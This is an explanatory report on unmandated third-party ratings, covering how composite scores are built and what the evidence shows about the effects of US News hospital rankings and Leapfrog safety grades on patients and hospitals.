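# Third-party ratings and league tables that no law requires

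## What is an unmandated rating, and how could it change an organisation?

An unmandated rating is a published grade, score or rank that an outside body, the rater, gives an organisation. No law requires the rating, and the organisation need not cooperate. Raters include newspapers, nonprofits, investor groups and groups of employers that buy health care. They grade hospitals, companies and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence. Most hope the organisations will improve as a result. Some publish a league table, which ranks organisations by score, so one can rise only if another falls. Others give letter grades, so every organisation could in principle get an A.

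Economists treat such ratings as one kind of quality disclosure. In their review of the literature, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) distinguish private raters from mandatory disclosure and from certification. Under mandatory disclosure, a regulator orders sellers to report certain facts in a standard format. US carmakers, for example, must measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency. Under certification, the seller chooses to apply and often pays a fee, so an organisation that expects to fail can choose not to apply. An organisation may not be able to avoid an unmandated rating, because a rater that works from public information can grade organisations that never asked to be rated.

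Credit ratings are a poor guide to what a rater can achieve with publicity alone. No law made John Moody start issuing them in 1909, and Dranove and Jin list Moody's bond ratings alongside those of hospital raters. But bond issuers now usually pay for their own ratings, and financial regulators have written ratings into their rules, so a large borrower can hardly do without one.

### The main cases

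US News & World Report, a US media company, ranks hospitals by specialty. For its 2025-26 edition, it evaluated almost 4,500 hospitals and gave 16% of them some form of "Best Hospitals" designation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US News' 2025-26 Best Hospitals lists home in on outcomes*. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other purchasers of health care, grades general hospitals on patient safety. It has issued these A-to-F grades since June 2012 and now does so twice a year, according to its *Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Town Hall Call* (2026).

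CDP, an environmental nonprofit, sends companies a climate questionnaire with the backing of its investor signatories and scores the answers. The ESG scores that commercial firms sell, mainly to investors, rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute grade AI developers, partly on their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models.

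### How a rater makes a rating

The rater starts by choosing indicators, the measured items that enter the rating. A hospital indicator may describe what the hospital has (nurses per patient), what its staff do (washing their hands) or what happens to patients (infections, deaths). This choice affects the result. In *The problem with composite indicators*, Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018) found that 15 of the 57 measures in the US government's Medicare star ratings for hospitals concerned heart and circulatory disease, so a hospital that wants more stars has reason to attend to its cardiology ward first.

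Raters then collect data from public records, their own surveys and expert opinion, often in combination. Leapfrog, for example, adds answers from a voluntary survey to figures that hospitals already report publicly, so a rating that no law requires may still rely heavily on government reporting programmes. Death and complication rates also need correcting, because some hospitals take sicker patients. Dranove and Jin describe the usual method, which divides a hospital's actual death rate by the rate that a statistical model predicts for the same patients at an average hospital, then multiplies the result by the national rate. If 18% of a hospital's heart-attack patients died, the model predicted 20%, and the national rate is 15%, the adjusted rate is 18 ÷ 20 × 15 = 13.5%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the model, and Dranove and Jin cite work in which different models produced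 markedly different rankings from the same deaths.

Some organisations will lack data on some measures. A rater can refuse to grade an organisation with too many gaps, as Leapfrog does when a hospital lacks scores on more than six measures of process and structure or more than five of outcomes. It can also average the available scores, or fill the gaps by a rule, which statisticians call imputation. None of these methods is neutral. When Medicare averaged the available scores, hospitals that reported on more areas of care were rated systematically worse, and Barclay and colleagues could not tell whether those hospitals gave worse care or the method favoured hospitals that reported less.

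Infection rates and survey answers come in different units, so the rater must put them on one scale before adding them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual mainly for people who build country rankings, describes the two most common methods. A z-score is the organisation's value minus the average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread). Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value from the organisation's value and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values, which gives a score from 0 to 1. When a lower figure is better, the rater reverses the scale. For example, if the best hospital has no infections per 10,000 patient-days and the worst has 5, a hospital with 0.5 gets a reversed min-max score of (5 − 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.9, or 90 out of 100.

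The composite score is usually a weighted sum:

S = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Here I₁ to Iₙ are the organisation's standardised indicators, and w₁ to wₙ are non-negative weights that add up to 1. The table applies this formula to two invented hospitals, North and South. In the second set of weights, the rater raises the weight on patient experience from 20% to 40% and reduces the other two weights proportionally.

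| | First weights | Second weights | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 50% | 37.5% | 90 | 60 |
| Nurse staffing | 30% | 22.5% | 60 | 80 |
| Patient experience | 20% | 40% | 50 | 80 |
| Composite, first weights | | | 73 | 70 |
| Composite, second weights | | | 67.25 | 72.5 |

North leads under the first weights and South under the second, although neither hospital has changed. The weight on patient experience only has to pass about 27% for them to swap places.

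Real raters make changes of this size. According to *US News revises Best Hospitals methodology* in Becker's Hospital Review, US News raised the weight of patient outcomes in its cardiology score from 45% to 80% and dropped specialists' opinions. US News may have had good reasons, but no calculation can prove a set of weights correct. The OECD calls all weights "value judgements", even equal ones, regardless of the method used to set them. In its example index of technology in 23 countries, South Korea ranks second or fifth depending on the weighting method, while Finland always ranks first.

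A weighted sum also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. The handbook gives the example of one country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another with 6 in all four areas. With equal weights, their sums are identical. Multiplying the scores and taking the fourth root instead gives the uneven country about 2.14 and the even one 6. This matters a good deal for patient safety, because excellent hand-washing does not make up for leaving surgical instruments inside patients.

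Many raters then convert the scores into grades. Leapfrog Group's hospital scores run from about 1.2 to 3.9 and average near 3.0, according to its *Explanation of Safety Grades* (2026). Leapfrog doesn't round them, so a hospital at 3.2019 gets a B. In spring 2026 it gave 917 As, 740 Bs, 646 Cs, 55 Ds and 5 Fs, according to *The Leapfrog Group Releases Spring 2026 Hospital Safety Grades* (2026), a news item from ASCP, a US pathologists' society. Grading makes small differences in score more visible. In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022) recalculated Medicare's stars for 3,339 hospitals with equal weights for each area of care. Hospitals moved by an average of only 2.6 places in a hundred, yet 24.5% got a different number of stars, usually one more or one fewer. Standardising the measures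 differently changed the stars of 55.4%.

*Composite measures of quality of health care*, a review of the methods in use, found that some studies report large shifts in hospital rankings when the method changes, while others report closely matching results. Readers can judge whether a rating depends heavily on the method only if the rater publishes the margin of error along with the grade. When Barclay and colleagues checked in 2018, Leapfrog published its composite without a margin of error or a test of other weights.

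### Four routes from publication to behaviour

Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, described two pathways by which measurement might improve health care. People might select better providers, or providers might change the care they give. Splitting each pathway in two is useful because different evidence would reveal each part.

A rating may change which organisation customers choose. For example, patients may go to the hospital with the better grade, and the others then improve to win them back. If this happens, customers should switch only after the rating is published, and more of them should switch when the grade contradicts what people already believed. The effect should also be larger for a planned hip replacement than for a heart attack. The recorded effects are often modest. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that published ratings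 of health plans led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to switch, since most people stay with the plan they have. After New York State began publishing report cards on heart surgery, higher-ranked hospitals gained no significant market share in general, but shares shifted at hospitals whose rank was a surprise.

Purchasers and investors may put pressure on a rated organisation, since one employer can steer thousands of patients and one fund can sell a large block of shares. If they do, contracts, prices or shareholdings should change after the grade, and organisations that depend on the purchaser should improve more than others. Pressure can also discourage the behaviour being rated. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research in which companies rated as generous donors afterwards gave less. The researchers suspect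 that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money, and they found that analysts and institutional investors did penalise firms with favourable ratings.

Managers may act to protect their reputation even if no customer leaves. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, predicted that poorly rated firms would respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply. India's Green Rating Project, which graded large pulp and paper plants, fits that prediction. According to a study that Dranove and Jin review, dirty plants cut their pollution substantially and cleaner ones did not, though the dirty plants also had more to cut. The evidence that concern for reputation drives improvement would be stronger if badly graded organisations improved even when their customers could not go elsewhere, and if they responded more to a public grade than to the same figures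 sent privately. However, one study of 42 American states found that laws holding schools to account raised test scores, while publishing school report cards added nothing.

A rating may change an organisation by showing staff where they fall short. The Leapfrog Group offers its survey to hospitals partly as a benchmark, so that wards can compare themselves with others in the state and the country. If ratings worked mainly in this way, private feedback would work about as well as publication, and most gains would be on items where staff had overrated themselves. But staff also have to act on what they learn, and Berwick and colleagues blamed weak follow-through partly on health organisations' limited capacity to lead change.

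Several routes may operate at once, and any of them can reward a higher score whether or not the care behind it is better.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing rated organisations with unrated ones does not reliably show what a rating did, because the two groups usually differed before anyone rated them. Where participation is voluntary, organisations choose whether to be rated, so a gap between the groups may reflect only who signed up. The direction of this bias is hard to guess. In one study that Dranove and Jin discuss, only about half of US health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, agreed to disclose their quality through a national accreditation body. Those that allowed publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped. In another study, websites with a paid-for privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without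 one.

Correlation also cannot show that a rating caused an improvement, because well-run hospitals may both answer surveys and have few infections. It is a good way to express how closely two raters agree. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two quantities rise together along a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises.

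Difference-in-differences compares the change at rated organisations with the change at unrated ones. Suppose infections fall from 10 to 7 per 10,000 patient-days at rated hospitals, and from 12 to 10 at unrated hospitals over the same years. The estimated effect of the rating is 3 − 2 = 1 infection prevented per 10,000 patient-days. Comparing only the two groups' final rates, or only the rated hospitals' rates before and after, would give an estimate of 3.

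That estimate depends on the assumption that, without the rating, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before the rating, and they can look for cases where the organisations did not choose to be rated. *Shamed and Able*, an earlier version of Toffel's work with Chatterji, used such a case, in which a large rating agency widened its coverage to firms it had not rated before.

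Even if rated and unrated organisations had followed parallel trends before the rating, two problems remain. The worst performers in any one year have often had bad luck as well as bad practice, so they tend to look better the next year even if no ratings are published. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In simulations that Barclay and colleagues cite, about 30% of US hospitals would change their Medicare stars from one year to the next by chance alone. Unrated organisations can also read the ratings, and if they improve in case they are rated next, difference-in-differences will understate the rating's effect because the comparison group has improved too.

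## Do US News hospital rankings move patients and hospitals?

US News first ranked hospitals in 1990, and at least one careful study has found that patients who could plan their treatment followed the rankings. There is much less evidence that the rankings led hospitals to give better care. Both effects depend on what earns a hospital a high rank, and US News has changed those criteria a great deal, most recently in August 2026.

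### How US News makes the rankings

Best Hospitals has two parts. The specialty rankings order hospitals in fields such as cancer and urology and are meant for the most difficult cases. The Procedures & Conditions ratings, which US News added in 2015, sort hospitals into bands for more common care such as hip replacements and pneumonia. The 2026-27 edition covers 14 specialties and 23 procedures and conditions, according to Advisory Board's *US News unveils this year's list of top hospitals* (2026).

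For 11 of the specialties, US News relies largely on public data, especially Medicare claims, the bills hospitals send to the US government's insurance programme for older people. In ophthalmology, psychiatry and rheumatology, it uses only the opinions of specialist physicians, taken from three years of surveys. In the data-based specialties, it ranks the top 50 hospitals and labels some lower-placed ones "High Performing", such as those in places 51 to 100 for cancer. Fierce Healthcare counts 178 hospitals with at least one top-50 place.

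In cardiology, the 80% weight on outcomes now covers 41 measures, Becker's Hospital Review reports. US News also stopped counting how many heart patients a hospital treats, and it removed nurse staffing and advanced technology from several specialties. The staffing and technology figures came from an annual survey that hospitals fill in for their trade association. *US News to update adult specialty rankings methodology* reports that patients' ratings of how well nurses communicated replaced nurse staffing. In those specialties, hospitals that hire more nurses now gain points only if their patients do better or rate their nurses' communication more highly.

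Adams, Binger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Methodology U.S. News & World Report 2025-2026 Best Hospitals* how the Procedures & Conditions ratings worked in the previous edition. US News looked at patients aged 65 and over, and generally rated a hospital only if it had at least 15 inpatients. It adjusted the inpatient outcomes for 38 other illnesses patients might have, then combined outcomes with measures of staffing and treatment in a weighted score. For each procedure or condition, it rated the top 30% of hospitals, up to about 500, "High Performing", the bottom 20% "Evaluated", and the rest "As Expected".

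Until 2025, US News called that bottom band "Below Average" rather than "Evaluated". A patient could easily read "Evaluated" as neutral, or even as a mild compliment, which must weaken any pressure that a bad rating puts on managers. The method also somewhat favours large hospitals. A busy hospital with modestly good results can get a better rating than a small one with better results, because the small hospital's results are more likely to be due to luck. This is statistically sound, but it makes it harder for a small hospital to prove that it is good.

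The Honor Roll names 20 hospitals that do well in many areas of care. A hospital earns points for its specialty ranks and its High Performing ratings, and in 2026 it needed at least 307 of a possible 556. US News ranked these hospitals by number until 2023, when it switched to an unranked list. Johns Hopkins welcomed the change in *The Johns Hopkins Hospital Is Named to the Best Hospitals Honor Roll* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2023), saying that US News's data "do not allow for meaningful distinctions" between leading hospitals. Johns Hopkins has done very well in these rankings, so it had little to gain from saying this.

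US News has reduced the weight it gives to expert opinion over three decades. The 1990 rankings were based entirely on a survey of physicians. From 1993, US News gave equal weight to opinion, death rates and other features of the hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *US News to adjust standards for hospital rankings* reports a large cut in the weight on opinion in 2023, including a drop from 27.5% to 15% in fields such as cancer and urology. The table shows the stated weights for cardiology.

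| Edition | Outcomes | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s and early 2000s | about 33% (deaths only) | about 33% |
| 2022-23 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 2023-24 | 45% | 12% |
| 2026-27 | 80% | 0% |

The 2023 cut followed a backlash from some medical schools over how US News made its lists, according to Advisory Board (2023). Ben Harder, who runs health analysis at US News, wrote that patients do consider reputation when they choose a hospital, but that the medical professionals he consulted generally thought subjective data should count for less.

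### Do patients follow the rankings?

The best evidence on patients comes from the economist Devin Pope's *Reacting to Rankings* (2008), which used records of every Medicare inpatient in California from 1998 to 2004 and data from a sample of hospitals in other states from 1994 to 2002. Pope sorted patients into US News's specialties and counted how many each ranked hospital treated from January to June, when nearly all of these patients could have seen the previous autumn's rankings. This gave him 446 observations, nearly half of them from California, each for one specialty at one hospital in one year. He chose Medicare patients partly because hospitals can't change the price these patients pay, and partly because their insurance lets them choose among many hospitals.

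Highly ranked hospitals draw more patients for all sorts of reasons, so Pope compared each hospital's specialty with itself in other years. His model was, in simplified notation:

ln(Y) = βR + h + t + e

Y is the number of patients, and R is the most recently published rank, reversed so that a rise means an improvement. The term h is a constant for each specialty at each hospital, which absorbs anything that stays the same over time, such as location. The term t absorbs changes that affect all hospitals in a given year, and e is the remaining variation. β is roughly the proportional change in the number of patients when a hospital climbs one place.

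Pope found that climbing one place in the rankings brought 0.88% more non-emergency patients. The standard error was 0.23 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.3%. The average specialty in his sample moved 5.49 places a year, up or down, which Pope reports as a change of about 5% in non-emergency patients. The average specialty treated 120 non-emergency Medicare patients in each half-year, so 5% is about six people. Pope found changes of a similar size in revenue.

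Overtaking another ranked hospital in the same state had a larger effect (6.8%), but a hospital usually has to climb several national places to gain one place in its state. When Pope included both ranks in the model, the effect of the national rank fell only slightly, to 0.74% per place, while the state effect fell to 3.1% and was no longer statistically significant. Overtaking a hospital in the same state may well have an additional effect, but 446 observations were too few to detect it.

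A new cancer wing could both raise a hospital's rank and attract patients who had never heard of US News. To check for this kind of effect, Pope looked at emergency patients, who have little time to compare hospitals. If ranked hospitals or their neighbourhoods were simply growing, emergency numbers should have risen too. His estimate for these patients was −0.34% per place in the ranking, which he could not distinguish from zero.

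A new wing might attract only people with planned operations, so the emergency comparison can't rule out that patients were reacting to better care and not to the rank. But US News's data were one to three years old when it published them, so patients reacting to better care should have moved before publication. Pope tested this by including both hospitals' current published rank and their next one in the model. The estimated effect was 0.84% per place for the published rank and 0.35% for the next one. The second estimate was not statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

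US News printed a score out of 100 next to each rank, so Pope could separate the effect of the rank from that of the score. In 1997, the University of California's San Francisco hospital was sixth for digestive disorders and its Los Angeles hospital was seventh. The next year San Francisco's score fell and it dropped to eighth, below Los Angeles. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between their scores changed by the same amount, but neither hospital changed rank. Patients who cared only about quality should have reacted equally to both changes. Across the whole sample, Pope still found an effect of 1.0% per place after allowing for the scores. A hospital's real quality is unlikely to jump exactly where its rank does, so this is strong evidence that people were responding to the published rank and ignoring the more informative score beside it.

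Pope can't say who those people were. Only 12% of Americans in a survey he cites said newspaper or magazine ratings would have a lot of influence on their choice of hospital, and doctors may have referred some of the patients who switched to hospitals that had moved up. Hospitals also advertise good ranks, so some patients may have responded to an advertisement without seeing the list. The ranking would still be the cause in either case, but a rank that nobody advertised might have a smaller effect.

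His national totals are also less secure than his main result. He calculated that 1,788 patients in his sample chose a different hospital because of the rankings, then scaled this up to more than 15,000 patients and $750 million nationally between 1993 and 2004, assuming that his largely Californian sample was typical. Heart care was the only individual specialty with a statistically significant effect, of about 1.7% per place, although the estimated effects for all seven specialties he could test were in the same direction. For patients with private insurance or Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, the effect was around 30% smaller and less certain.

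All the hospitals in Pope's study were already ranked, so it doesn't show what happens when a hospital first enters the top 50. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the newer, outcome-based rankings. The closest comparison is New York's official report cards on heart surgery. One study that Pope reviews found that hospitals marked significantly worse than average lost patients, while those marked better gained none.

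### Does a higher rank mean better care?

Patients who followed the rankings that Pope studied may not have ended up at better hospitals. He examined 350 scores from the 2000 edition and found that reputation alone explained about 95% of the differences between them. Death rates alone explained less than 1%, although US News said it gave the two equal weight.

US News had not put reputation and death rates on a common scale. The share of physicians who named a hospital among the best varied much more between hospitals than death rates did, so reputation almost entirely determined the rankings. According to Pope's figures, a hospital with 20% fewer deaths than expected scored about 1.2 points higher than one with the expected number. A hospital could gain the same amount if one more physician in every hundred named it among the top five.

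Sehgal (2010), in *The Role of Reputation in U.S. News & World Report's Rankings of the Top 50 American Hospitals*, found much the same about a later edition. He ranked hospitals in 12 specialties by reputation alone and compared his rankings with the published ones. They agreed on the top hospital in every specialty and on 91% of the top ten. Among the top 50 hospitals, reputation had little relation to objective measures of quality. Reputation can reflect things a database misses, such as skill with very rare diseases. But a reader who thought two-thirds of the score came from hard data would have been misled about what decided the order.

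*Association of Rankings With Cardiovascular Outcomes at Top-Ranked Hospitals vs Nonranked Hospitals in the United States* (Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt, 2018) compared patient outcomes at the 50 top-ranked cardiology hospitals with those at more than 3,000 others. Among heart-attack patients, 11.9% died within 30 days at the ranked hospitals and 13.2% at the others. For heart failure, the figures were 9.5% and 11.9%. Patients also rated the ranked hospitals higher, at 3.9 stars against 3.3.

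However, ranked hospitals had a higher 30-day readmission rate for heart failure, at 21.0% against 19.2% elsewhere, and did no better than other hospitals on readmissions after heart attacks or bypass surgery. Part of the heart-failure gap may exist because more of their sickest patients survived long enough to be readmitted. US News counted survival in its score, so the lower death rates at ranked hospitals partly reflect how it chose them. A patient with heart failure would still have had good reason to prefer a ranked hospital, but the comparison doesn't show that the ranking made those hospitals better.

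US News has since removed opinion from its cardiology rankings, which offers a rough test of how much opinion had distorted the top of the list. Harder told Healthcare Innovation's *Hospital Rankings According to U.S. News* that the top eight heart hospitals were the same in 2026 as in 2025, despite the new weights. If reputation had kept hospitals with poor results at the top, some of them should have fallen. But Harder was defending his own product, and opinion had already shrunk to 12% of the score. The list changed more lower down, and Harder told Southwick (2026), in *U.S. News releases 2026 Best Hospitals*, that more small hospitals had earned recognition under the new method.

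US News still ranks hospitals in rheumatology by their reputation among specialists. Johns Hopkins came first in 2026 for the 22nd year running, according to Bennett (2026), in *2026-2027 U.S. News & World Report Best Hospitals by Specialty Rankings*. It may well be the best, but specialists may also name it partly because US News has ranked it first for two decades. A survey of opinion can't separate these explanations.

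Faulty data can also make a rating misleading. *Consumer Rankings and Health Care* (Hota and colleagues, 2016) examined the patient safety score that US News had given the researchers' own hospital, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. The score used Medicare data to count complications such as bedsores. Hospitals add a code to show which problems were present on admission, but when the Rush team compared US News's data with the hospital's own records, they found that some of these codes were missing. As a result, some problems that patients already had when they arrived counted against Rush. The hospital's staff obviously wanted a better score, but other people can check whether codes are missing. Hospitals that receive many very sick patients from elsewhere would be especially exposed to this error.

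US News dropped the patient safety indicators in its 2019-20 edition, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *U.S. News & World Report Best Hospitals Rankings 2019–20 Methodology*. By 2023, Rush had made the Honor Roll four years in a row, and it is on the list again in 2026. US News changed several other parts of its method in the same years, so Rush's place on the Honor Roll doesn't show that its care improved.

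### How hospitals respond

Marketing is the best-documented response. In a mid-1990s survey that Pope cites, more than 85% of hospital chief executives knew of the rankings and had used them in advertising. Southwick describes hospitals in 2026 promoting their rankings on billboards and social media. Many also pay US News to license its "Best Hospitals" badge, though Adams and colleagues state that licensing it has no effect on a hospital's rank.

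Hospitals also try to raise their ranks. Many health systems want to climb, ideally onto the Honor Roll, according to Advisory Board (2023), a research and consulting firm that offers advice on how to do so. This is good evidence that they want a better rank, but a hospital could act on such advice by treating patients better or by keeping fuller records.

A hospital's adjusted death rate depends on how ill its patients appear in its records. Suppose that staff at the hospital in the earlier example, which had an adjusted rate of 13.5%, record more of their patients' other illnesses, such as diabetes or kidney disease, and the predicted rate rises from 20% to 22.5%. With the actual rate still at 18% and the national rate at 15%, the adjusted rate falls to 18 ÷ 22.5 × 15 = 12%, although just as many patients died. The new figure is more accurate if the old records were incomplete, but less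 accurate if staff exaggerated the diagnoses. Medicare also pays more for patients with certain recorded complications, so hospitals would have a reason to record more illnesses even without US News, and the increase can't all be attributed to the rankings.

Evidence that the rankings change care is much weaker. A hospital that wants a better outcome score could hire specialists or follow up with discharged patients more closely, and some surely have. But Pope did not study how hospitals responded, and he left open whether their response would do good or harm. A rise in the rankings doesn't show that care changed either, because US News keeps changing its rules. A small hospital that entered the list in 2026 may have given the same care as in 2025, when US News gave more weight to size.

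The new weight on outcomes could also cause harm if the adjustment for how sick patients are is imperfect, because a hospital could then lower its death rate by turning away the riskiest patients. Pope reviews research concluding that New York's report cards led hospitals to do this, and that heart patients in the state did worse than those elsewhere as a result. No comparable study shows that US News has led hospitals to turn patients away, but the incentive is stronger now that outcomes make up 80% of the score, up from a third.

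In June 2023, Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, announced that it would stop actively participating in the rankings and would not market its place in them. San Francisco's city attorney opened an inquiry into the rankings the same month. Penn complained that US News gave too much weight to inpatients and people on Medicare, Chief Healthcare Executive reported. US News continued to rank Penn, and one of Penn's hospitals made the Honor Roll that August.

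Some of US News's later changes went in the direction Penn wanted. In 2025 it began to include older patients in private Medicare plans in its survival measure, and in 2026 it gave more weight to outpatient results. US News had been moving towards outpatient data before Penn's announcement, so the withdrawal may have made no difference. In 2026 the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania is on the Honor Roll, and U.S. News & World Report (2026) ranks it first in Philadelphia.

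## Have the Leapfrog Group's standards and grades made hospitals safer?

US News publishes its rankings mainly for patients. The Leapfrog Group's founders expected employers to have more influence, because they pay for many patients' care and a hospital can hardly ignore its largest customers. Hospitals that meet some of Leapfrog's standards have had lower death rates than those that don't, but showing that Leapfrog made them safer is much harder. The best evidence that it changed anything concerns the test of prescribing software in its survey.

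### The employers' plan

In its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. In November 2000 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, founded Leapfrog to use the combined buying power of its members, according to Leapfrog Group's *From the 2009 Leapfrog Hospital Survey*. By 2008 Leapfrog had more than 65 members, including public agencies, and together they bought care for more than 34 million people. One employer has little influence over a hospital that treats only a few of its staff, but dozens of employers asking for the same things might have more. They could steer employees towards hospitals that met Leapfrog's standards, or pay those hospitals more.

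Leapfrog began with three standards. It wanted doctors to enter prescriptions into software that warns them of errors, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. It wanted hospitals to staff intensive-care units with intensivists, doctors who specialise in intensive care. And it wanted patients needing certain high-risk treatments to go to hospitals with experience of them. *Highlights of Leapfrog Survey Results* lists seven such procedures and three conditions in newborn babies. It also lists a later addition, a score for 27 other safe practices endorsed by the National Quality Forum, a US standards body for health care. The standard on high-risk treatments depended most on purchasers, because it works by moving patients between hospitals and need not make any hospital safer.

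Hospitals report on the standards each year in Leapfrog's free, voluntary survey, and Leapfrog publishes each hospital's results. In 2009, 1,244 hospitals completed the survey. By spring 2026, about 2,360 had taken part in at least one of the last two surveys and had enough data for a grade.

In 2012 Leapfrog added an A-to-F Safety Grade that patients could read at a glance. Leapfrog used Medicare data to grade hospitals that had not answered its survey. The first edition graded 2,651 hospitals on 26 measures, according to KFF Health News' *Lots of ‘C’s As Hospitals Get Graded For Patient Safety*.

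### How Leapfrog calculates the grade

Leapfrog Group's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) lists 22 measures for the spring 2026 grades. Half of the grade covers a hospital's staff, equipment and procedures, along with its patients' opinions, and the other half covers harm to patients. The table groups the measures by source. Its weights add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Measures | Source | Weight |
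|---|---|---|
| Computerised prescribing, bar-code checks on medicines, intensive-care staffing | Survey | 18.8% |
| Nursing hours and hand hygiene | Survey | 9.6% |
| Two safe practices, on leadership and safety culture | Survey | 6.3% |
| Patients' opinions of communication, responsiveness and discharge information | Medicare | 15.3% |
| Five types of infection | Survey, or Medicare if missing | 21.6% |
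| Injuries, surgical deaths and other complications | Medicare | 28.5% |

About 35% of the grade therefore depends on information that Leapfrog gets only from its survey. The grade doesn't include the referral standard.

To set the weights, Leapfrog first calculates a raw weight for each measure:

raw weight = evidence + (impact × opportunity × number of component measures)

Evidence is 1 or 2, depending on the strength of the research behind the measure. Impact runs from 1 to 3 and reflects how many patients a problem affects and how badly it harms them. Opportunity is 1 plus the standard deviation divided by the mean, capped at 3, so a measure counts for more when hospitals differ widely on it. Intensive-care staffing has a raw weight of 2 + (3 × 1.61 × 1) = 6.83. Leapfrog then scales the raw weights so that each half of the grade adds up to 50%, which gives intensive-care staffing 6.8%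 of the total.

The measure with the most weight, at 15%, is PSI 90, a Medicare composite of ten complications such as bedsores and sepsis after surgery. Leapfrog gives it an evidence score of only 1 but counts it as ten measures.

A hospital can raise its Leapfrog score more by hiring intensivists (intensive-care doctors) than by eliminating bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins), although the intensivists may help with the infections too. Leapfrog converts each result to a z-score, reverses the sign for harms, and adds 3 to the weighted sum. A hospital that moves from the lowest category of intensive-care staffing, worth 5 points, to the highest, worth 100, gains 95 ÷ 42.38 × 0.068 = 0.15, where 42.38 is the measure's standard deviation and 0.068 is its weight. A hospital that had as many central-line infections as a statistical model predicted, and then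 eliminated them, would gain only 1 ÷ 0.486 × 0.046 = 0.09.

Leapfrog's grades work more like a league table than the letters suggest, because they use z-scores, which compare each hospital with the current national average. The average score therefore stays near 3.0 even if every hospital becomes safer. An A requires a higher score than that, so hospitals cannot all get one.

### Did purchasers use the results?

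Employers seem to have made little use of the grades, at least by 2019. *Hospitals cut safety-related patient deaths by 22% since 2016* (2019), an article from HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, reports that Leapfrog's director of operations, Erica Mobley, saw growing interest but answered "Not really" when asked whether employers were using the grades. Some health insurers were discussing whether to favour hospitals with better grades, but she had not yet seen any do so. Her answer deserves a good deal of weight because Leapfrog had an incentive to report success.

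Some areas have few hospitals with good grades, and an employer can't easily exclude the only hospital in town. HFMA reports that employers were instead arranging for staff to have expensive planned operations at selected specialist centres. That resembles Leapfrog's referral standard, but it puts little pressure on the local hospital to prevent infections.

Leapfrog also won an award in 2019 for an online calculator, according to Leapfrog Group (2019). Employers can use it to estimate how many people on their health plans die from avoidable errors and how much those errors cost. An employer that knows the cost still has to find its staff a better hospital and persuade them to go there.

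Publicity may have mattered more than purchasing. Mobley had seen more hospitals advertising their grades on billboards. Patients may also avoid hospitals with bad grades. In a ruling on how Leapfrog scored hospitals that skip its survey, a federal judge in Florida noted that walk-in traffic had fallen at five hospitals after they received low grades (Southwick, 2026, *Leapfrog Group’s legal battle over hospital report cards*). The hospitals were suing Leapfrog, so they had reason to stress the damage. It would also be important to know whether walk-in traffic fell at nearby hospitals with better grades.

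### Do hospitals with better scores give better care?

A 2008 study compared 1,860 hospitals that Leapfrog had asked to adopt its first three standards. At hospitals with computerised prescribing, 15.2% of heart-attack patients died within 30 days, against 16.7% at hospitals without it and 17.8% at those that didn't report. Hospitals with computerised prescribing also scored higher on the quality of heart-attack care, at 95.2% against 92.0% and 90.1%. The results for intensive-care staffing and referral were broadly similar.

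Prescribing software is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because hospitals that could afford it at the time probably had more money than others, and perhaps better managers.

The safe-practices score, which was based on hospitals' descriptions of their own procedures, did much worse in a study published the next year. Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009) reports that Dudley and his colleagues divided 155 hospitals that had answered the 2006 survey into quarters by score. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%, from the lowest-scoring quarter to the highest. A shorter version of the survey, covering 13 practices, did no better.

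The Society of Hospital Medicine pointed out that the study's sample covered only 14% of the hospitals that had reported scores to Leapfrog. Leapfrog responded to the study by citing its limitations and calling for more research. Overall deaths are also an imprecise measure of safe practices. A hospital could prevent many falls and infections without much change in its death rate, because most patients survive them.

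Smith and Meddings, at the University of Michigan, compared the safe-practices scores that 1,089 hospitals had reported with 2013 data on harms that safe practices ought to prevent. On every practice but one, more than half of these hospitals gave themselves a perfect score. None of the scores was related to rates of bloodstream or urinary infections from catheters, which hospitals had to report to Medicare. Hospitals with better scores for giving staff feedback on safety were somewhat less likely to receive a Medicare penalty, but the researchers tested enough practices that one such result could be chance.

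These answers could still have a large effect on the grade. The researchers calculated how grades would have changed at 1,080 hospitals that had not reported safe-practices scores if they had done so. A score at the bottom of the range would have lowered the grade by at least one letter at 98% of the hospitals, while a median score would have raised it by at least one letter at 49%.

Smith argued that this method penalised hospitals for reporting anything short of perfection, according to Michigan Medicine's *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades*. Leapfrog now counts only two of the practices, but the problem remains. In spring 2026 the average leadership score was 117.78 out of 120. Under Leapfrog's formula, a hospital reporting a perfect 120 gains 0.01, while one reporting 100 loses 0.08.

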